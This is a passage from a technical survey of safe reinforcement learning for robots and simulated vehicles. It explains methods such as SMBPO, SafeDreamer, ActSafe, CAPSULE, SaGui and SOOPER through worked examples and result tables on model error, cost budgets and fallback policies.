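3. Pick a recorded state, let the policy choose an action, and let a randomly chosen network predict the next state. Continue from there for ten steps, and repeat this from many recorded states.
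4. Update the policy and critic on a mixture of 10% real and 90% imagined transitions.
5. Run the new policy on the real system for an episode, add the data and return to step 2.

The engineer specifies which states are unsafe, such as the robot having fallen. The agent can therefore recognise a fall in an imagined trajectory before it has fallen in reality, provided the model predicts the fall correctly. But steps 1 and 5 still take place on the real system, and nothing protects that system during step 1.

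With a large enough fixed dataset, an agent can skip both of those steps. *VLM-SAFE* (2025), for example, trains a driving policy on imagined trajectories from a world model learned from recorded driving.

### How small errors grow

Each imagined step starts from the previous prediction, so errors accumulate. Suppose the model's error in a single step is ε, and the system multiplies any existing difference between two states by L at each step. After k steps the error can reach

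$$e_k=\varepsilon\left(1+L+\dots+L^{k-1}\right)=\varepsilon\,\frac{L^k-1}{L-1}$$

With a one-step error of 1 cm, this gives:

| Imagined steps | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 cm | 1 cm | 1 cm |
| 5 | 4 cm | 5 cm | 6 cm |
| 10 | 7 cm | 10 cm | 16 cm |
| 15 | 8 cm | 15 cm | 32 cm |
| 50 | 10 cm | 50 cm | 11.6 m |

In a well-damped system (L = 0.9), old errors fade, so the total never exceeds 10 cm. In an unstable one, such as a robot balancing on one leg, errors grow until the prediction is useless. The table's assumption that ε stays the same is also optimistic. As Thomas and colleagues point out, an inaccurate prediction may be unlike anything in the training data, which makes the next prediction worse.

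SMBPO limits model error by starting every imagined trajectory from a recorded state and stopping after ten steps. This works only if ten steps are enough to foresee a violation. The car in the earlier example needs about a quarter of a second to stop on the floor with better grip. At ten decisions a second, stopping takes at most three steps, so the imagined trajectory includes any unavoidable collision. At 100 decisions a second, stopping takes about 25 steps, and the designer would need longer trajectories, which have larger errors.

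The same number of steps determines how large SMBPO's penalty must be. Let H* be the longest possible delay between a violation becoming unavoidable and the violation itself. SMBPO treats an unsafe state as a trap in which the agent receives −C at every later step, and Thomas and colleagues prove that a crash never pays if

$$C>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}}-r_{\max}$$

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. For rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H* = 10, C must exceed 0.106. An agent heading for a crash can collect at most about 9.6 in discounted reward beforehand, and a penalty of 0.106 at every step afterwards cancels that out. Ray and colleagues had argued that nobody can work out the right penalty in advance. The formula does so, but only for a ban on all violations and only if the designer knows an upper limit on H*.

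The proof covers deterministic systems with an exact model. Thomas and colleagues extend it to a learned model that predicts a set of possible next states, as long as the set always includes the true one and the agent assumes the worst state in the set will occur. In their experiments, this assumption made the agent too cautious to explore well, so they used the average prediction instead. The proof therefore doesn't cover the algorithm they tested.

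SMBPO was tested on four simulated robots that had to move forward without falling over or, in one case, touching the ground with its head. It earned at least as much reward as the model-free methods, including versions of Recovery RL and SQRL, with a fraction of the violations. A model-based agent without the penalty learned from about as little data but committed more violations, so the model alone doesn't explain the improvement.

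### Using disagreement between networks

The networks in an ensemble start from different random weights and train on the data in a different order. Their predictions tend to be similar where data are plentiful and to differ elsewhere. Suppose three networks predict that a car will be 20, 22 and 24 cm from a hazard after five steps, and 2, 15 and 31 cm from it after twelve. The standard deviation of the predictions rises from 1.6 cm to about 12 cm.

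An algorithm can end the imagined trajectory once the disagreement passes a threshold, for example 5 cm. This prevents the agent from learning from the unreliable part, but it also leaves out any safety violations there. An uncertain route could therefore look harmless unless the algorithm assigns a pessimistic value to the point where the trajectory ends.

The alternative is to keep the trajectory and add the disagreement to the cost, as SPiDR does with engineered simulators. At 0.05 per centimetre of disagreement, the penalty in the example is 0.08 after five steps and about 0.6 after twelve. As with SPiDR, the penalty misses errors that all the networks share, which can occur here because the networks learn from the same data.

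### SafeDreamer: a safe policy at the end

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) uses a world model to learn from camera images. One version uses a Lagrange multiplier to train its policy on 15-step trajectories generated by the model. Another plans before each decision. It uses the model to predict the outcomes of 500 action sequences, keeps the best, generates similar ones and repeats this six times. If enough sequences meet the cost limit, it chooses among them by reward; otherwise it favours those with the lowest predicted cost.

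Planning ahead doesn't guarantee safety, even with a perfect model. Huang and colleagues tested a planner that used the real simulator instead of a learned model but had no critic to estimate costs beyond 15 steps. The planner struggled to stay safe in a task with moving obstacles.

SafeDreamer is designed to produce a final policy with almost no cost. After 2 million training steps on five camera-based Safety-Gymnasium tasks, the version with the trained policy earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier world-model method, with 94.3% less cost. On a racetrack with barriers, its cost was 0.43 per episode, compared with 56 for an agent without a safety limit, though its reward was about a fifth lower.

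Huang and colleagues set the cost limit to 2 for the camera tasks because the learned cost model predicts a small cost even in safe states. With a limit of 0, the planner might reject every action sequence. They also found that SafeDreamer's ability to reduce cost depended heavily on how well the world model reconstructed images and how much information it could store.

These methods do not protect the first episodes. SafeDreamer, for example, collects its first dataset with a random policy. In a car-racing task where skidding incurs a cost, it reached almost zero cost within 200,000 steps, which is fast for this field but long enough for the car to skid many times.

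### ActSafe: a safe policy in every episode

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) is designed to keep every policy within the budget, including the first. The paper proves that it does so with high probability if the agent starts with at least one safe policy and its model gives valid margins of error. The guarantee resembles DOPE's but applies to continuous states. It also assumes that the agent knows the cost function and that the system responds smoothly to actions.

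ActSafe accepts a new policy if it is close enough to one already known to be safe. Suppose the budget is 25 and the worst plausible cost of a known policy is 15. The agent can try a new policy whose behaviour could add at most 8 to that cost, for a total of 23, but not one that could add 12, for a total of 27. If further data from the known policy reduce its worst plausible cost to 13, the second total falls to 25 and the agent can try that policy too.

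For this reason, ActSafe ignores reward at first. It runs the safe policy whose outcome the model predicts with the least certainty, because this gives the most information about which other policies are safe. It switches to maximising reward after a fixed number of episodes.

In simulations of a pendulum and a pole on a cart, the agent explored for ten episodes without violating the safety limit. A version that relied on the model's best estimate violated the limit but later earned more reward. These tests used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that calculates the uncertainty of its predictions but works poorly with large amounts of data or camera images.

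For camera images, ActSafe switches to an ensemble of world models and adds their disagreement to the cost. Because As and colleagues consider it impractical to guarantee safety with randomly initialised networks, every agent in these tests first collected 200,000 steps of data, or 200 full episodes, without a penalty for unsafe behaviour. If each episode had a cost of 100 against a budget of 25, as in the earlier Lagrangian example, the excess would total 15,000 units, five times what the Lagrangian agent accumulated before it became cautious.

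After this warm-up, ActSafe violated the constraint much less than LAMBDA, CPO and SafeDreamer's trained-policy version, and earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA. SafeDreamer generally did worse than LAMBDA on both safety and reward, whereas Huang and colleagues had reported that SafeDreamer had a lower cost than LAMBDA. The two comparisons used different cost limits (25 and 2) and different camera views, so neither ranking necessarily holds for a new task.

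Training in a simulator can replace the warm-up. In another experiment, the agent practised for 300,000 steps in one version of a Safety Gym task and then continued in a version with different motor gearing and floor damping. Without the disagreement penalty and a cautious optimiser, the agent did not always stay safe after the change.

Restricting exploration can even speed up learning. In a pole swing-up task with rare rewards, ActSafe learned enough about the dynamics in a million steps. A similar method without safety limits needed 1.25 million, apparently because it explored a much larger set of states.

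### Correcting actions with a barrier function

All these methods limit a policy's predicted behaviour. A *control barrier function* can instead correct individual actions just before the robot performs them. The designer chooses a function h(s) that is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative in unsafe states. To keep the speed v below 2 m/s, h could be 2 − v. For a car approaching an obstacle, h could be the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance, which accounts for the car's momentum.

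The filter allows an action only if

$$h(s_{t+1})\ge(1-\alpha)\,h(s_t),\qquad 0<\alpha\le 1$$

If h starts at or above zero and every action satisfies this condition, h never becomes negative. A smaller α makes the robot approach the boundary more gradually.

*CAPSULE* (Narava, Verma and colleagues, 2026) learns the required dynamics model by training an ensemble of networks on a million recorded transitions before the agent starts learning. Each network predicts the change in state as f(s) + g(s)a. Because the effect of the action is linear, the smallest correction that satisfies the condition is quick to calculate.

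Suppose a robot moves at 1.6 m/s under the 2 m/s limit, so h = 0.4. With α = 0.5, h must be at least 0.2 after the next step, which allows a speed of up to 1.8 m/s. The model predicts that motor command a will produce a speed of 1.5 + 0.5a. If the policy outputs a = 1, the predicted speed is 2.0 m/s. The largest acceptable command is 0.6, so the filter subtracts 0.4. If the prediction could be wrong by 0.1 m/s, the largest acceptable command falls to 0.4 and the filter subtracts 0.6.

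CAPSULE's printed formula subtracts this margin from the predicted state, which is cautious when low values are dangerous, such as a small distance to a wall. For h = 2 − v, subtracting the margin would make the robot look slower and therefore safer than predicted, so the margin has to be added, as in this example.

The margin also averages the noise each network predicts and leaves out disagreement between the networks. It depends on the state but not on the action, so an untried action in a familiar state gets no extra margin. In the plant with the unknown valve, opening valve 3 would get the same margin as leaving it shut.

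When no action satisfies the condition, the filter allows a shortfall ε at a high penalty. If it allows the same shortfall at every step, h can fall to −ε/α. With ε = 0.1 and α = 0.5, the robot could reach 2.2 m/s. During training, another network learns to imitate past corrections, so the filter has less to correct.

Narava and colleagues tested CAPSULE on the simulated robots Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah, each with a speed limit. They compared it with TRPO-Lagrangian, PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS, another constrained method, all with a cost limit of zero. Over five runs per robot, CAPSULE had the fewest violations on every robot, with broadly comparable returns. TRPO-Lagrangian got higher returns on Hopper and Walker by exceeding the speed limit more often. Every method had more violations on HalfCheetah, where an episode continues after the robot topples or exceeds the speed limit.

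Narava and colleagues show the reduction as curves and give no percentage. The curves come from ten evaluation episodes after each policy update, so they don't count violations in the training episodes. CAPSULE had a million recorded transitions on top of its million training steps, while the three model-free methods had only the training steps. The recorded transitions came from "rollouts or demonstrations", and Narava and colleagues don't say how often these broke the speed limit.

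### Training entirely inside a world model

The car-racing agent of Kazantzidis and colleagues doesn't drive on the real track until its training is over, and it needs no hand-written reward. A world model first learns from the 600 recorded episodes mentioned earlier, each 1,000 steps long. A person then drives inside the model for ten episodes, about five minutes in all, and drives off the road freely. The person watches 500 pairs of short clips from these drives and labels each clip as safe or unsafe. If both clips in a pair are safe, the person also picks the better one.

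A reward model learns from the answers, with more weight on those about safety. On the real track, the agent simulates many action sequences, picks the one with the highest predicted reward, performs the first few actions in it, and then plans again.

With the safety answers, the car slowed down for turns and almost never touched the grass, though it covered less of the track. When a second person labelled the clips, the car averaged a return of 2,086 and stayed off the grass in all ten trials. Both people skipped 172 of 600 pairs, partly because the world model had produced garbled images. When the researchers changed the colours of both the road and the grass, the agent did significantly worse.

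The researchers made the recordings themselves, including the deliberate drives off the road. On a real track, driving off the road would be safe or dangerous depending on what was beside it. If 5% of the 600,000 recorded steps had been on the grass, the recordings would have included 30,000 unsafe steps, compared with roughly 50,000 for the ordinary agent trained directly on the track.

Far fewer recordings may be enough. With 25 episodes, the world model could barely reproduce turns, yet the agent that learned from safety answers lost little reward and stayed nearly as safe. Those episodes contain 25,000 steps, so even if half had been on the grass, that would be only 12,500 steps on the grass. With ten episodes, the agent could barely drive. A harder version with potholes and other cars generally needed more data.

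### Who bears the violations in the data

Each method has to get its first data from somewhere:

| Method | Aim | Source of the first data |
|---|---|---|
| SMBPO | Fewer violations during training | Random policy |
| SafeDreamer | Almost no cost at the end of training | Random policy |
| ActSafe | Every policy within the expected budget | Safe policies in theory, an unrestricted warm-up in the camera tasks |
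| CAPSULE | A correction for every unsafe action | Existing rollouts or demonstrations |
| Kazantzidis and colleagues | No real driving by the agent before deployment | A person who sometimes drove off the road |

A model trained only on data from safe behaviour has no examples of danger. If valve 3 is never open in the logs, the networks may make different predictions about what opening it does, in which case a penalty for disagreement keeps the agent from opening it. But they may also all predict that opening it has little effect, and then the penalty won't stop the agent.

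Safe data can be enough to train the model when the environment behaves similarly on both sides of the safety limit. If the speed limit is 2 m/s, a robot probably accelerates in much the same way at 1.9 m/s as at 2.1 m/s, so the model can predict a speeding violation it has never seen, and the designer's cost function marks it as unsafe. A collision or a burst pipe changes the dynamics abruptly, and data from ordinary driving or pumping give little indication of what happens afterwards. If the designer has already marked contact as unsafe, though, the model may only need to predict that contact will happen.

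If the data do include failures, those failures have already harmed someone or something. Kazantzidis and colleagues recommend using records of past failures, which cause no new harm, or staging controlled ones. For example, a vehicle can stop gently against foam barriers, and a robot can drop plastic cups instead of porcelain ones. Near a cliff, they would treat the edge as unsafe so that nobody has to record a fall. These substitutes reduce the harm but also change what the model learns. A model trained on foam barriers predicts that a car stops gently, so the agent will avoid real barriers only if people also label contact as unsafe.

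ActSafe's theory starts from a safe policy, which avoids violations while the first data are collected. Wendl and colleagues also start with a cautious policy, which they combine with a learned world model. The agent can then move outwards from familiar behaviour as its model improves. But ActSafe's proof assumes a known limit on how abruptly the consequences can change when an action changes, and nobody knows that limit for valve 3.

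## Continuing to learn on the real system

A pretrained policy rarely does the real job well, because the simulator is imperfect and the exact task is often unknown in advance. The agent therefore has to keep learning after deployment. Loading the pretrained networks into an ordinary constrained algorithm and resuming training is the obvious approach, but it can make a safe policy unsafe.

*Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* tested this approach with CPO and SAC-Lagrangian on Safety Gym robots. The agents first trained in a version of each task that rewarded them for moving around and kept the usual cost signal for hazards, then trained to reach a goal. Pretraining made neither algorithm safer during the second phase, and it sometimes led to worse final policies. It produced a much better final policy than training from scratch only for CPO on the simplest of the three tasks.

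### Why ordinary training undoes the pretraining

One cause is the new reward. A policy network has no separate part that stores safety, so an update that improves steering towards the goal can also change how the robot avoids hazards. While the agent was rewarded for movement, driving in circles on open floor was as good as anything else. Once it is rewarded for reaching the goal, the quickest route may lead through a hazard. A pretrained reward critic makes this worse because it still scores actions by how far they move the robot. SAC-Lagrangian, which kept its old reward critic, had particular trouble adapting.

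Critics can also be wrong because they learned from different data. *Marvel* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that learn from recordings before they continue on the live system. Algorithms for recorded data raise the estimated cost of actions missing from the recordings, to keep the policy close to what the data cover. Because most recorded steps are safe, the critic also assigns very low costs to familiar actions, even unsafe ones.

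Chen and colleagues compared the critics' scores with the results of running the policy. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if the critic ranks actions in the correct order, 0 if its order is unrelated to the correct one, and −1 if its order is exactly reversed. The table shows results for two simulated tasks, with starting situations taken from the recordings, before and after a correction described below.

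| Task and critic | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BallCircle, reward | −0.39 | 0.83 |
| BallCircle, cost | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| CarRun, reward | −0.51 | 0.83 |
| CarRun, cost | −0.43 | 0.49 |

In CarRun, the uncorrected cost critic tended to rank dangerous actions as safer than harmless ones.

The third cause is the Lagrange multiplier λ. In the earlier worked example, the policy became cautious only when λ reached 6. Suppose pretraining ends with λ = 6 and a cost of 20, under the budget of 25, and the new run resets λ to 0. The new run then has no penalty on cost, and λ stays at 0 until the cost exceeds 25. If the policy then drifts to a cost of 100 per episode, λ takes four batches to reach 6, as it did for the untrained agent.

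Copying the old multiplier may not work either. In BallCircle, one algorithm for recorded data finished with λ at about 1,500, while the live algorithm needed about 0.65. With λ at 1,500, the agent would practically ignore reward.

These errors can also make the agent too cautious, which is what usually happened when Chen and colleagues simply resumed training with the old policy and critics. In BallCircle, the agent's cost stayed far below the limit of 20, and it earned less reward than an agent learning from scratch. The large violations came when they corrected the critics but started λ at 0. Starting λ at 0.65 kept the corrected agent's cost under control, but they had to find that value by trial and error.

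### Marvel: correcting the critics and the multiplier

Marvel keeps the pretrained policy and repairs the other two parts:

1. Before live training, it holds the policy fixed and retrains both critics on the recordings, without the artificial penalty on unfamiliar actions.
2. During this retraining, it adds a bonus to the estimated reward and to the estimated cost wherever the policy is unsure what to do. The agent is then keen to explore those situations but also expects them to be costly.
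3. During live training, it sets λ with a PID controller whose constants change with the recent cost.

For example, the proportional constant K_P changes according to

$$K_P\leftarrow K_P\left(1+\alpha\tanh\frac{\bar c-d}{\bar c}\right)$$

where c̄ is the average cost over recent steps and α sets the speed of adjustment. With a limit of 20, an average cost of 40 and α = 0.1, K_P grows by about 5% per update. Once the cost falls below the limit, K_P shrinks again, which reduces the oscillations that a fixed controller can cause.

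Chen and colleagues tested Marvel in ten simulated environments, with five runs in each and the same controller settings throughout. It generally earned at least as much reward as the alternatives, and brought its cost under the limit. In BallCircle and CarCircle, it found a good policy in fewer than 15 updates of three episodes each, or fewer than 45 episodes in total.

But the cost can spike in the first few of those updates. The corrected critics push the agent towards high-reward, risky actions, and the controller reacts only after the cost has risen. The correction also helps little outside the recordings. From random starting situations in CarRun, the cost critic's rank correlation was still only 0.13 afterwards. Marvel therefore shortens the dangerous period but doesn't remove it, so an engineer who can't tolerate the spike needs something that protects the system while the new policy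 learns.

### Guided safe exploration

*Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* proposes *SaGui*, short for "safe guide", which doesn't retrain the safe policy at all. It keeps that policy as a *guide* and trains a separate *student* for the real task:

1. In the source environment, train the guide with SAC-Lagrangian. It doesn't know the future task. Its only rewards are for the distance it moves at each step and for varied actions, and it must stay within the safety budget.
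2. Freeze the guide, move to the target environment and create a new student network.
3. Let the student act from the start of each episode.
4. After the first step that incurs a cost, let the guide act until the episode ends.
5. Train the student on data from both policies. Reward it for reaching the goal and, while it is unsafe, for acting as the guide would.

Without the reward for movement in step 1, the agent could avoid cost by standing still. A guide trained only to act randomly within the budget was also safe, but it explored a smaller area.

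The student's reward in step 5 is

$$r''=r+\beta\log\pi_{\text{guide}}(a\mid s)$$

where r is the ordinary task reward and β is the student's own Lagrange multiplier for safety. Suppose the guide would choose one action with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.05. The logarithms are about −0.7 and −3.0. With β = 2, the less guide-like action costs the student an extra 4.6 points of reward, but with β = 0.1 only 0.23. The student therefore imitates the guide closely while it is over budget and becomes more independent as it gets safer.

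Learning from the guide's data can also distort the student's critics, because the student might never act as the guide does. SaGui reduces this problem with importance weights like those in the Dejavu method, kept between 0.1 and 2. It also takes three quarters of each training batch from the student's own steps.

The experiments used three navigation tasks with 1,000-step episodes and ten runs per method:

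| Task | Robot | Obstacles | What moves between episodes | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Point | 1 hazard | Nothing | 5 |
| Semi-dynamic | Car | 4 hazards, 4 vases | The goal | 8 |
| Dynamic | Point | 8 hazards, 1 vase | Everything | 25 |

SaGui stayed within the budget on average throughout training in all three tasks. CPO and SAC-Lagrangian, starting from scratch, exceeded it early in the two easier tasks and never became safe in the dynamic one. EGPO, in which an expert takes over from the student, was the only other method to stay safe throughout. But EGPO's expert had already learned the target task, and its student was still unsafe without the expert at the end of training, whereas SaGui's student was safe on its own by then.

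In the static task, the researchers also changed one part of SaGui at a time:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Only the student acts | Over budget early in training, safe later |
| Only the guide acts | Safe training data, but the student doesn't learn a policy that is both safe and optimal |
| Imitation reward with a fixed or steadily falling weight | Still safe, but slower learning |
| Guide trained without the reward for movement | Still safe, but slower learning |

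Early safety therefore comes from letting the guide take over, while the imitation reward mainly speeds up learning. Safety also depends on the rule for taking over. A version that handed control from guide to student on a fixed schedule went over budget in the two harder tasks, because the schedule was not based on how safe the student had become.

### The guide takes over after the first unsafe step

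SaGui switches control to the guide after the student has incurred a cost. This suits a budget of 25 unsafe steps, because one step uses little of it, but it can't prevent a catastrophe caused by a single step. If the student drives off a cliff or opens a valve that bursts a pipe, the guide takes over too late. Wendl and colleagues' cautious policy, by contrast, can take control before the risky action.

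If the guide is trained with a cost budget, that budget should be slightly below the task's, because any cost the student incurs before the guide takes over adds to the total. Suppose the student's first step costs 1 and the guide's expected discounted cost from there is 5. With γ = 0.99, the episode's expected cost is 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95, which exceeds the static task's budget of 5. Training the guide with a budget of 4 would lower this to 4.96.

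The calculation also assumes that the guide can handle any position the student leaves the robot in. A guide that keeps the robot still is safe on open floor, but if it takes over inside a hazard, the robot stays there and incurs a cost at every remaining step. A useful guide must therefore be able to move the robot out of hazards as well as avoid them.

SaGui's theorem covers only the guide acting alone. It proves that a guide that is safe in the source environment is also safe in the target if the actions are the same, the target's budget is at least as large, and the target's extra information has no effect on future cost. In the experiments, the extra information was the direction of the goal, which the algorithm hid from the guide. The theorem therefore assumes that everything relevant to safety works the same way in both environments, which is not true if the target has a heavier robot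 or a more slippery floor.

### Guides for a robot that handles differently

Zubia and colleagues kept SaGui's switch but made the guide's training harder by disturbing its actions in the source environment. The guide therefore had to stay safe even when the robot didn't do exactly what the guide commanded. They tried random noise, an adversary that chose disturbances to raise the cost, and a reward for varied actions. The noise level α sets how much of the final action comes from the disturbance.

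They then tested each guide alone on 64 combinations of robot mass and friction, using eight values of each between 50% and 150% of the original. Task 1 had one fixed hazard, task 2 had five that moved between runs, and task 3 had eight moving hazards and eight vases. The table gives the cost for guides trained with random noise, first for the worst combination and then averaged over all 64.

| Noise level α | Task 1 (budget 5) | Task 2 (budget 8) | Task 3 (budget 25) |
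|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 805 / 317 | 863 / 269 | 537 / 89 |
| 0.12 | 874 / 438 | 843 / 179 | 90 / 34 |
| 0.23 | 2.3 / 0.2 | 91 / 22 | 286 / 127 |
| 0.29 | 3.2 / 0.1 | 96 / 18 | 859 / 168 |
| 0.35 | 135 / 12 | 272 / 59 | 834 / 190 |

At a noise level of 0.29, the worst cost fell from 805 to 3.2 in task 1 but rose from 537 to 859 in task 3. Zubia and colleagues warn that these figures come from a single batch of guides, so they don't show which noise level is best. The figures do show that some guides perform far better than others when the physics changes. In tasks 2 and 3, no guide from any of the three methods kept even its average cost within the budget.

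Zubia and colleagues also prove that a guide remains safe in the target environment if it stays safe under every change in the source dynamics up to a certain size. That size must be at least the largest difference between the two environments, which nobody knows beforehand. No general formula gives the noise level needed for this much protection, and as with a robust CMDP, a feasible policy may not exist.

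A guide that is safe on its own can still be bad at rescuing a student. In task 1, the guide with a worst cost of only 3.2 had a worst safety jump-start of +195%, meaning that the excess cost of the first episodes on that robot was almost three times that of an agent learning from scratch. When students sampled their actions from a learned distribution, every guide had at least one combination of mass and friction on which the guided start was worse than starting from scratch. Deterministic students nearly always started better than from scratch, even in the worst case, but they could get stuck repeating the same action, so Zubia and colleagues had to add a lot of noise to the students' actions.

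A student was trained to the end only in task 2, on a robot with 1.5 times the original mass and half the friction. With the guide from noise level 0.29, the jump-start was close to −100%, and the agent was safe from the start. It also earned much more reward at first than a student with an ordinary SaGui guide. This is an encouraging result on a difficult robot, but the comparison covers only two guides on one combination of mass and friction. As mentioned earlier, the same guide gave a more dangerous start than learning from scratch on its worst combination.

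### A teacher with an adjustable threshold

If the cost rises gradually before an accident, a guide can take over in time. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, use such a cost for changing lanes on a simulated motorway. At speed v and distance x from a nearby vehicle, it is

$$c=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{x}{1.2\,v}\right)$$

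with x in metres and v in metres per second. At 20 m/s, the cost is 0 at any distance above 24 metres, 0.25 at 18 metres and 0.75 at 6 metres. The teacher, their name for the guide, takes over for the rest of the episode when the cost exceeds a threshold τ. At τ = 0.25, it would take over at 18 metres, while there is still room to brake.

The threshold changes after each round of training:

$$\tau\leftarrow\tau+0.5\,(r^*-\hat r)$$

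Here r̂ is the share of recent steps in which the teacher drove, and r* is a reference value, for which 0.05 worked best. If the teacher drives 25% of the time, τ falls by 0.1 and the teacher intervenes earlier. If it drives 1% of the time, τ rises by 0.02. Once a student has stopped improving, a higher threshold leads to fewer interventions, which raises the threshold again until it reaches a fixed maximum. The car may then get much closer to other vehicles before the teacher intervenes.

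The student also imitates the teacher through the same kind of reward as in SaGui. The table gives results for the finished policies in medium simulated traffic and in recorded traffic from a Californian motorway. "Fine-tuning" means starting from the teacher's policy and training it further.

| Method | Cost, simulated | Crash rate, simulated | Crash rate, recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive teacher | 0.11 | 1% | 9% |
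| EGPO | 0.60 | 3% | 11% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.84 | 3% | 10% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.68 | 5% | 15% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 1.69 | 8% | 39% |

During training, the adaptive method also had the lowest cost most of the time and kept its crash rate low. Replacing the adjustable intervention threshold with a fixed setting raised the final crash rate in medium traffic from 1% to 6%. The teacher didn't need to be good at the task. The teacher alone and the finished student both crashed in 1% of episodes, but the teacher earned 30 points of reward and the student earned 47.

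The results in recorded traffic are much weaker. Nine crashes in 100 episodes would be intolerable on a road, and the lead over fine-tuning is only one percentage point. The recorded vehicles also follow their original paths whatever the agent does, so they can't brake to avoid it. Huang and colleagues prove a limit on how far the combined policy's reward can differ from the teacher's, but they don't claim that the policy meets the safety constraint.

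### Adding safety from recorded preferences

Some policies earn high reward but have not learned to be safe. *PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) corrects such a policy before it acts again, using 100 recorded runs labelled safe and 20 labelled unsafe. The method does not require a numerical cost for each step.

The method adapts *direct preference optimisation*, a technique for training language models on pairs of better and worse answers. For each state in a safe run, PREFINE treats the recorded action a⁺ as the better one and samples an alternative a⁻ from the current policy as the worse one. It then compares how the new policy π and the original policy π_ref rate the two:

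$$\Delta=\log\frac{\pi(a^+\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+\mid s)}-\log\frac{\pi(a^-\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-\mid s)}$$

Training increases Δ. If it doubles the probability of the safe action from 0.2 to 0.4 and halves that of the alternative from 0.5 to 0.25, then Δ = log 2 + log 2 ≈ 1.39. For unsafe runs, the recorded action is treated as the worse one and the policy's alternative as the better one. Another term trains the policy to copy the safe runs directly. Without this term, the reward collapsed within 10,000 training steps.

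Verma and colleagues tested PREFINE on 12 simulated tasks. On their scale, a cost of 1 is exactly the limit.

| Task | Original policy: reward / cost | After PREFINE: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 0.93 / 8.04 | 0.93 / 0.13 |
| HalfCheetah, speed limit | 0.99 / 8.01 | 0.86 / 0.15 |
| BallRun | 0.95 / 3.88 | 0.41 / 0.41 |
| CarCircle | 0.97 / 4.58 | 0.54 / 1.23 |

CarCircle was the only task that ended over the limit. The loss in reward ranged from none for Ant to more than half in BallRun.

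The comparisons are noisy because the policy's alternative isn't always worse than the recorded safe action. With HalfCheetah, the share of comparisons with contradictory safety labels fell only from 70% to about 62% over the period Verma and colleagues examined. The method also needs examples of unsafe behaviour, although 20 runs are far fewer than most of the datasets described earlier contain.

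PREFINE trains on recordings without the agent acting, so training causes no violations, but it also can't detect differences between the recordings and the real system. If ordinary training resumes afterwards, the new reward and a badly chosen multiplier can make the policy unsafe again.

### Adapting without changing the weights

An agent can't lose its pretrained skills through further training if its weights never change. In *in-context reinforcement learning*, the network receives the history of its actions and their results as an extra input. Pretraining on many tasks teaches it to use that history, so it can improve on a new task with its weights frozen.

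Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, add past costs to the history and let the user supply a cost budget as another input. During pretraining, the agent plays K episodes of each task and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K}G_k\right]-\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big(0,\;\mathbb{E}[C_k]-\delta\big)$$

where G_k and C_k are the reward and cost of episode k and δ is the budget. The maximum prevents safe episodes from offsetting unsafe ones, as they could in Liu and colleagues' weaker guarantee. After each update, λ changes according to the episode with the highest expected cost.

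The tests were deliberately hard. In a 9 × 9 grid with 25 obstacles, the agent knew its own position but couldn't see the obstacles or the goal. Two simulated robots, Point and Car, had their obstacle sensors switched off. Obstacles and goals were mostly near the centre of the map during pretraining and near the edges in the tests. In all three settings, the agent's average reward over 16 test tasks rose and its average cost fell over successive episodes. A larger budget led to bolder behaviour and more reward.

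The agent learned where the obstacles were by hitting them, so the early episodes had the most collisions. Freezing the weights prevents forgetting, but it doesn't help the agent avoid a hazard it can't see. Moeini and colleagues prove that the stable solutions of their training procedure keep the expected cost of every episode within the budget, including the first, but this applies to the task used in pretraining, not to a new one with obstacles in unknown places.

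### Choosing among policies from the simulator

A more restricted option is to pretrain many different policies and use real trials only to choose between them. Rituraj Kaushik and colleagues proposed a method of this kind, SafeAPT, in 2022. It starts with the simulator's predictions of each policy's reward and safety, runs one policy on the robot and corrects the predictions for similar policies. It then chooses the next trial by looking for high reward among the policies whose updated predicted safety is acceptable.

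Suppose the budget is 25 and the simulator predicts costs of 5, 12 and 18 for three policies, with higher rewards for the costlier ones. The robot tries the first, and it costs 9. If the model adds the same error of 4 to the other two predictions, they become 16 and 22. With a margin of 6 for uncertainty, the cautious estimates are 22 and 28, so the robot can try the second policy but not the third. If the second then costs 13, the estimated error and the margin both shrink, and the third may become acceptable.

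Each trial runs a complete policy that already works in simulation, so the robot never goes through a phase of nearly random behaviour. However, it can't learn a policy outside its collection. If every policy in the collection brakes too late for the real floor, more trials can only identify the least bad one. The first trial also relies entirely on the simulator. If the simulator has an error that affects one policy but not its neighbours, such as a missing glass door along that policy's route, the robot won't discover the error until it tries that policy.

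## Handing control to a fallback policy

Choosing among ready-made policies limits what a robot can learn, while further training can destroy the safety it started with. Wendl and colleagues avoid both problems with SOOPER ("Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL"). A new policy learns freely while the pretrained one stays available as a fallback. The new policy may act only while the fallback could still take over and finish the episode within the budget. Unlike SaGui's guide, the fallback takes over before an action that might use up the budget. It can come from a cautious simulator method such as SPiDR or from recorded data.

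### The switching rule

When the learning policy proposes an action at step t, SOOPER calculates

$$\Phi_t=C_{<t}+\gamma^t\,\bar Q(s_t,a_t)$$

C_{<t} is the discounted cost incurred so far in the episode. Q̄ is a pessimistic forecast of the cost still to come if the robot performs the proposed action and then follows the fallback policy. If Φ is below the budget d, the robot performs the action. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over for the rest of the episode.

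Suppose d = 25, the accumulated cost is 12, and the robot is at step 50 with γ = 0.99. The discount is 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605.

| Forecast | Total | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 + 0.605 × 20 = 24.1 | Learning policy |
| 23 | 12 + 0.605 × 23 = 25.9 | Fallback policy |

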